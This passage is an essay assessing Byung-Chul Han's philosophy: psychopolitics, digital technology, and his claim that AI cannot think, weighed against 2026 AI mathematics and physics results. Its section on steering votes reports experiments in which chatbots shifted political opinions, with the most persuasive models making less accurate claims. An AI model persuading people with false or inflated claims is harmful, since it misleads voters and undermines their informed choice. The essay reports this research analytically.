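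Han writes as if one age of power had followed another, even where he allows that old and new kinds mix. A warehouse worker whose scanner times every item she picks is a counterexample. Managers use the scanner's data to discipline her body, and she doesn't mistake this for freedom. Han could keep most of his theory by saying that psychopolitics supplements discipline rather than replacing it, but he would lose the dramatic claim that we live under a new kind of rule.

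*Han, lector de Foucault* also says that Han forgets the importance of perspective in the panopticon, a prison design in which a guard in a central tower can watch any inmate without the inmate knowing when. Han rightly stresses that prisoners tried to avoid being seen, while social media users want to be seen. But the view is still unequal, because the company can see what its users do and they cannot see how it ranks them.

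The third criticism is that nobody can step outside power relations altogether, as Foucault insisted. *Psychopolitics* ends with a figure who seems to do so, the idiot, whom Han takes from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. The idiot stays silent and unconnected and can therefore think something completely new. This is an attractive picture of a philosopher, but it offers very little practical guidance to someone like a warehouse worker.

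### What does "digital" mean?

Chang Pérez looked for a definition of digital technology in Han's work and found hardly any. The closest is in an interview, where Han derives "digital" from *digitus*, the Latin for finger, and says that the digital reduces human action to the fingertips. Chang Pérez points out that we cannot learn how a technology works from the origin of a word.

He accuses Han of a fallacy of composition, attributing to a whole what is true only of a part. Some algorithms are used to hold people's attention and sell the information people reveal, but others sort lists or encrypt messages. He compares Han's argument to condemning all music because of the bad effects of reggaeton. He also thinks a Kindle is no more dangerous to its owner than the books on it.

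The Kindle is an unlucky example, because Amazon can record what its customers read and highlight. But it supports the objection to Han in another way, because a screen can display a novel without sending data about its reader. The Kindle sends that data because a company decided it should. Chang Pérez contrasts Han with the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who says in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* that surveillance capitalism is a logic that puts technology to work, not the technology itself. If Han adopted her distinction, he could still condemn the business of tracking people, but he could no longer say that digital technology must have these effects.

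Chang Pérez thinks that Heidegger, Han's main philosophical source, was more balanced than Han. In a 1955 speech, Heidegger said it would be foolish to attack the technical world blindly and short-sighted to condemn it as the devil's work. He recommended *Gelassenheit* (releasement), which means using devices without letting them take over. Han once accused Heidegger of lacking releasement himself, pointing out that the world contains Mickey Mouse as well as herons. Chang Pérez makes the same accusation against Han, who finds no place in his own world for digital things.

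### Can data steer a vote?

In its summary of *Infocracy. Digitization and the Crisis of Democracy*, the publisher Matthes & Seitz Berlin says that people use digital psychometrics to try to influence votes "by circumventing conscious decision-making". Psychometrics here means working out someone's personality from data such as their "likes". Nobody disputes that people try this, and the British firm Cambridge Analytica sold it as a service to political campaigns. But psychopolitics is a form of rule only if the attempt works.

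The best-known evidence in Han's favour comes from a study of online advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Sandra Matz and colleagues (2017) showed about 3.5 million people Facebook advertisements for products including make-up, and matched some of the advertisements to personality traits inferred from likes. The matched advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than the others. But Facebook's software helped decide who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Buying make-up is also very different from choosing a president, so the results may not apply to elections.

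Experiments on politics give Han less support. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, used survey experiments to match messages to kinds of people. Targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more on average, but mainly on one of the two policies tested. Using more than one personal characteristic did not help further. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages tailored to individuals and tested them on 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but not measurably more so than untailored ones.

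Later experiments with chatbots were much larger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. In an average test condition, people moved about 9 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective techniques would raise this to about 16 points. Personalizing the conversation added less than one point. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%.

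The size of these effects supports Han's worry that machines can shift political opinions. Real elections seem harder to influence, but not impossible. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points.

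How the chatbots persuaded people fits Han's theory much less well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. People could read these claims and argue with them, so the chatbots persuaded mostly through conscious thought. Knowing the individual also mattered little, which undermines the link between data profiles and control that defines psychopolitics.

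The British experiments fit another part of *Infocracy* better, where Han says that information simply piles up, while truth is selective. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A voter who changes her mind after twenty plausible claims, several of them false, has decided consciously but on bad grounds.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a voter at home can close the window. Newer models may also be more persuasive than the ones tested. Han may be right about the slower influence of ten years of personalized feeds, but experiments with conversations of a few minutes do not test it.

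### A thinker of resistance?

Juan David Almeyda Sarmiento's reply to Ávila Gaitán's attack on Han's prize appeared in October 2026 in *El Diplo*, the Colombian edition of *Le Monde diplomatique*, and Ceballos posted it online. Almeyda teaches philosophy at the university in Bucaramanga where Chang Pérez wrote his thesis. He argues that Han's books are more than decaffeinated philosophy because they don't only describe the present but also contain a project of resistance to psychopolitics.

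Almeyda groups Ávila with other Spanish-language critics who find Han hollow, including the Argentine psychoanalyst Jorge Alemán and the Mexican psychologist David Pavón-Cuéllar. In *Diferencia entre sujeto y subjetividad*, Alemán (2016) criticizes Foucault, Deleuze and Negri. He accuses the postmodern left of treating subjectivity so completely as a product of power that it lost sight of the subject. He follows the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan in distinguishing the subject from subjectivity.

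The same objection applies to Han's darkest passages. If neoliberalism had produced the achievement subject entirely, no part of that subject would be left to grow tired of it. Almeyda's defence depends on some such part remaining as much as Alemán's criticism does, because without it nobody could resist. Almeyda titled a 2025 editorial *Byung-Chul Han, aliado del psicoanálisis* ("Byung-Chul Han, ally of psychoanalysis").

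A few years earlier, Almeyda (2022) had described what this resistance might look like. *Prácticas de la amabilidad* builds "practices of kindness" out of Han's books, along with what Han calls a "praxis of delay", both meant to oppose a society of performance and competition. Almeyda also wrote a book on Han's thought, *Hacia una ética del jardín* (2023), which he introduced to newspaper readers in the editorial *¿Por qué leer a Byung-Chul Han en Colombia?* (2024). There he says that Han tries to sketch a project of emancipation, and that he himself developed passages on the East that Han had left unfinished.

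Han's work contains ideas for resistance, but Almeyda has done much of the work of developing them, and the result is mostly a way for an individual to live. Slowing down and being kind could well help someone who is worn out, and might make her a better colleague. Strikers also stop working, but they stop together and make demands of a particular employer. Han doesn't explain how people who have learned to stop on their own might come to do that.

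## Does what AI can now do refute his claim that it cannot think?

Han's *Non-things* has a chapter on artificial intelligence. The book came out in German in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and in Brazil as *Não-coisas* (2022). Purple Magazine printed the start of the chapter in English as *the idiots revolution* (2023). Han writes there that artificial intelligence cannot think because "it cannot get goosebumps".

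Han also makes two claims in the chapter that have little to do with goosebumps: that data yield correlations but never concepts, and that AI brings nothing new into the world. The AI results of 2026 bear directly on both, but it is much less clear that they bear on what he says about goosebumps.

### Goosebumps

Han thinks that the world has to grip a person before she can form a concept of anything in it. He takes this from Heidegger's account of attunement. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger writes that a mood has already opened up the world as a whole before we can direct ourselves towards anything in particular. Someone walking through a dark park, for example, is already uneasy, so a snapping twig matters to her as soon as she hears it, without her first collecting sounds and deciding to be afraid of one.

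On this view, a mood is more than a private feeling that colours a neutral world. Han even writes that the mood is the world. He applies this to philosophy too, saying that doubt sets the tone for Descartes and wonder for Plato.

Han argues that a machine starts with data, without first being gripped by anything. He calls it "apathetic" in the Greek sense of lacking *pathos*. It can calculate very fast, but being moved would only interfere with its calculations. He concludes that it has no world and therefore cannot think.

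Part of Han's argument depends on the German word *Stimmung* (mood), which is related to *Stimme* (voice) and *stimmen* (to tune). The connection lets him move from mood to a voice that thinking listens for, and then say that AI is deaf to it. Chang Pérez's complaint about *digitus* applies here too, since the relation between these words is not evidence about machines.

Han wrote his doctorate on attunement (*Stimmung*), and Morán Roa, in *Las cuestiones fundamentales de «El corazón de Heidegger»*, finds the resulting book valuable for understanding his later ones. Han has not dropped the subject. The title of *La tonalidad del pensamiento* (Paidós, 2025), a book that grew out of lectures he gave in Portugal in 2023, contains the musical word that his Brazilian translator uses for *Stimmung*.

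Heidegger died in 1976, long before language models. Butierrez points out that Heidegger was trying to get beyond the limits of traditional metaphysics, while Han studies society and culture. When Han writes that according to Heidegger AI would be unable to think, he is drawing the conclusion himself, with help from the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom he cites twice. In the 1970s, Dreyfus had used Heidegger's ideas to argue that programs following explicit rules would keep failing at ordinary tasks because they had no background sense of what was relevant. Dreyfus was predicting what machines could do, but Han doesn't make clear whether he is too.

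### Correlations and concepts

Han's claim about data began as a reply to Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, who announced the end of theory in 2008. Anderson argued that nobody needs to know why people do what they do if we can measure it, and that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves". Han quoted him in *The Agony of Eros* (2012) and answered, "There is no data-driven thinking." West, who found that book exasperating, thinks Han noticed something important here. He grants that big data has made new kinds of analysis possible, from psychology to baseball statistics, but says that people who dismiss theory overlook how much of thinking consists of rules of thumb.

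*Non-things* leaves Anderson out and bases the reply on Hegel's ranking of kinds of knowledge. Lynx and hares can illustrate the ranking. The lowest kind is correlation: years with many hares tend to be years with many lynx. Next comes cause, since more hares feed more lynx. Then comes reciprocity, because the lynx also eat the hares. Full knowledge requires a concept, such as predation, that covers both animals and explains their relation. Han says that big data never gets beyond correlation and gives probabilities without reasons.

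In *Filosofía del Tiempo y el Trabajo en la Era Tecnológica*, Figueroa Guevara defends the conceptual density of Han's work against academic critics and stresses its roots in Heidegger and Hegel. This passage is good evidence for his view, because it contains an argument whose steps a reader can check.

Han's argument holds up well against Anderson. In the year of Anderson's essay, Google launched Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the spread of influenza. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated roughly twice as many doctor visits for flu as there were, partly because people also search for flu when it is all over the news. The program had no concept of flu with which to distinguish those searches from the searches of people who were ill.

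Language models are a harder case for Han. They learn statistical patterns from text, so he should expect them to get no further than correlation either.

### A proof and fifty calculations

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof, found by one of its models, of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the fewest edges one has to walk along to get between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957 the mathematician Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter is never larger than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its diameter is three, the largest this limit allows.

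Huiberts describes what happened next in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that broke Hirsch's limit, but only by about 5%. Researchers then asked whether a looser limit always holds if it is a polynomial, a formula built from fixed powers of the two numbers. They disagreed about the answer. The model proved that no polynomial is large enough. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proof also passed a check in Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before.

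Correlations could not have produced this result. To rule out every polynomial at once, a proof has to show what must be true of an infinite family of shapes, which establishes necessity rather than probability. Han also writes that calculation differs from thinking because it doesn't proceed from one conclusion to another, but this formal proof proceeds that way for 57 pages.

Han could reply that the model doesn't understand what it has proved. We usually test whether a student understands something by changing the problem, and *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with AI agents. It uses 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. Many are variations on calculations from recent papers, altered so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem requires adapting equations from a five-dimensional spacetime to four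 dimensions and writing a program to solve them, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars per answer. It still got 92% right without internet access, and Chandra and colleagues think this suggests that it has memorized much of the literature. Han is therefore right that AI learns from the past, but physicists also learn from it.

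The same researchers also give Han some support. They describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which people extend a known result with known techniques. A physicist's main job is to construct theories of the world. She then has to ask the right questions about a theory and turn them into calculations, and problems like theirs appear only at that late stage. Chandra and colleagues report that autonomous agents have succeeded in mathematics but have so far made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They think one could come soon, whereas Han considers the gap permanent.

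A test that comes closer to concepts gave mixed results. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models derive published results in physics and then work out what would follow if a theory's conditions were changed. Without tools, the models solved between 49% and 68% of the problems on published results and between 19% and 74% of those on altered theories. The two sets may not be equally hard, but a model that could only repeat its training data should have done badly on the altered theories, and the best score on them was higher than the best score on published results. Even with tools, the models made conceptual errors and left out arguments.

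Han wrote that artificial intelligence "never" reaches the conceptual level of knowledge, which is now false on any ordinary meaning of "concept". He could still defend the weaker claim that language models grasp concepts unreliably.

### Nothing new?

Han does say that AI cannot produce anything new. He writes that it learns from the past, that the future it calculates is not a real future, and that everything stays the same in the end. He bases this on another etymology, deriving "intelligence" from the Latin for choosing between. He therefore thinks AI only selects among existing options, ultimately between one and zero.

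This argument is too broad, because it would also rule out new books. A novelist can write a new book using an alphabet that existed before she was born. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture was new in the same sense, because specialists had disagreed for years about whether the conjecture was true.

A better question is how much of the novelty comes from the machine. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Did AI Just Solve one of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) points to the human research that came before and asks what counts as an AI discovery. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, writes that there are now major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, and that many are related to questions he has posed or studied. So people have mostly still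 chosen the questions. Faisal notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how far its researchers steered the work on the Hirsch conjecture. But Chandra and colleagues mention open problems that agents solved for people with no formal training in mathematics, who can hardly have supplied the decisive idea.

Han protects his claim by saying that AI cannot produce the new "in the emphatic sense", by which he means something like an entirely new way of thinking. His model is again the idiot from *Psychopolitics*, and he jokes that AI is too intelligent to be one. No AI has yet founded anything comparable to the philosophy of Plato or Descartes, but almost no human has either, and Han would not want to say that the rest of us have never had a new thought.

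### What performance cannot settle

The goosebumps argument can still hold despite all of these results, depending on what Han means by it. If it is phenomenology, as he calls his work in ArtReview's *Byung-Chul Han*, it is a plausible description of how thinking starts in people. Many mathematicians would say that a problem had to bother them before they made progress on it. But this doesn't show whether something without experience could reach the same theorem in another way.

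Han may be using "thinking" to mean an activity that includes being emotionally moved. A machine that feels nothing would then be unable to think by definition, however many theorems it proved. Nobody could refute that claim with a benchmark, but it would also give us no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular task.

Some passages in the chapter do seem to predict failures. Han writes that a fundamental mood acts like gravity, gathering words and concepts around it, and that thinking without one lacks an organizing structure. He quotes Heidegger's warning that without such a mood everything becomes a forced noise of concepts and empty words. If that were true of machines, a model without moods could not hold a 57-page argument together. A model has now done this, so either it has something like a mood or this kind of work doesn't need one.

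Han's best reply comes from Heidegger, who said in his lectures on thinking that science does not think. He meant that a physicist calculates within a framework that she doesn't question. Hegel, too, ranked mathematical proof below philosophical knowledge. If proving theorems was never thinking, AI has not started to think by doing it. This reply is consistent, but it removes most of the contrast between people and machines that gives the chapter its force. By this standard, the physicists who wrote the 50 problems were not thinking either, at least while they worked out the answers.

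The other half of the argument is that machines feel nothing. Han gives no evidence for this beyond saying that data cannot capture being moved. It may well be true, but it is hard to check. A surgeon had claimed that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. The mathematician Alan Turing replied in 1950 that by this standard the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. We don't normally demand such proof from each other. But we have more evidence about other people because we share a kind of body and a history with them, whereas a language model has learned to write about feelings from people who had them.

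Looking inside a model would help with only part of the question. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever a conversation turned threatening and made the model's answers more cautious. The pattern would function partly as fear does in a person. It would also resemble attunement in one respect, because it would affect what the model treated as important before it began to answer. This would seriously challenge the view that machines cannot have anything that functions like a mood. It would not show that the model felt afraid, because a description of what a state does leaves open whether being in it feels like anything.

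(Goosebumps are a poor test in any case. A frightened cat's fur stands on end by the same reflex, and Han would not call that philosophy, while some people never get them from music or ideas.)

### Slaves of our own creation

In his acceptance speech in Oviedo in October 2025, Han described AI as a political danger. La Nación quotes him as saying that he was not against it, and that it could be very useful for good and humane purposes. But he saw an enormous risk that people would become slaves of their own creation, and he warned that AI could be used to control and manipulate them. He said that technology without political control can take on a monstrous form and enslave people, and he wanted politics to regulate technological development with authority instead of trailing behind it.

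He used almost the same sentence in Barcelona in November 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı. He added that digitalization was speeding up the fragmentation of "the architecture of the soul". He said people needed shared narratives to build a life in common, and that a family helps the soul take root in a community. *Inteligencia Artificial y erosión de los vínculos comunitarios* (Saavedra Pérez, 2025) uses Han's thought to criticize AI's effect on community ties.

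A machine can be dangerous without thinking, so Han can consistently fear enslavement by AI while denying that it thinks. His warning about manipulation is about the people who use it. *Non-things* also describes how people can lose control without anyone intending harm. They follow the decisions of algorithms they cannot understand, he writes, and so gradually lose their power to act. For example, a bank clerk might turn down a loan because of a software recommendation, without being able to tell the customer the reason for it.

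Han's wording is less consistent than his position. In the first chapter of *Non-things*, he writes that people now make things think for them as well as work for them, and he calls the intelligence they put into things a higher form of spirit. In the chapter on AI, he says that AI has no spirit and cannot think. He probably uses the words loosely in the first chapter, where he extends Hegel's account of tools, and strictly in the later one.

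The speeches are consistent with the goosebumps argument if that argument is about what "thinking" means, but they fit badly with his claims that AI never gets beyond correlations and only repeats the past. A government that believed those claims would have expected no new mathematics from a language model in 2026, and it would probably regulate the next models too lightly.
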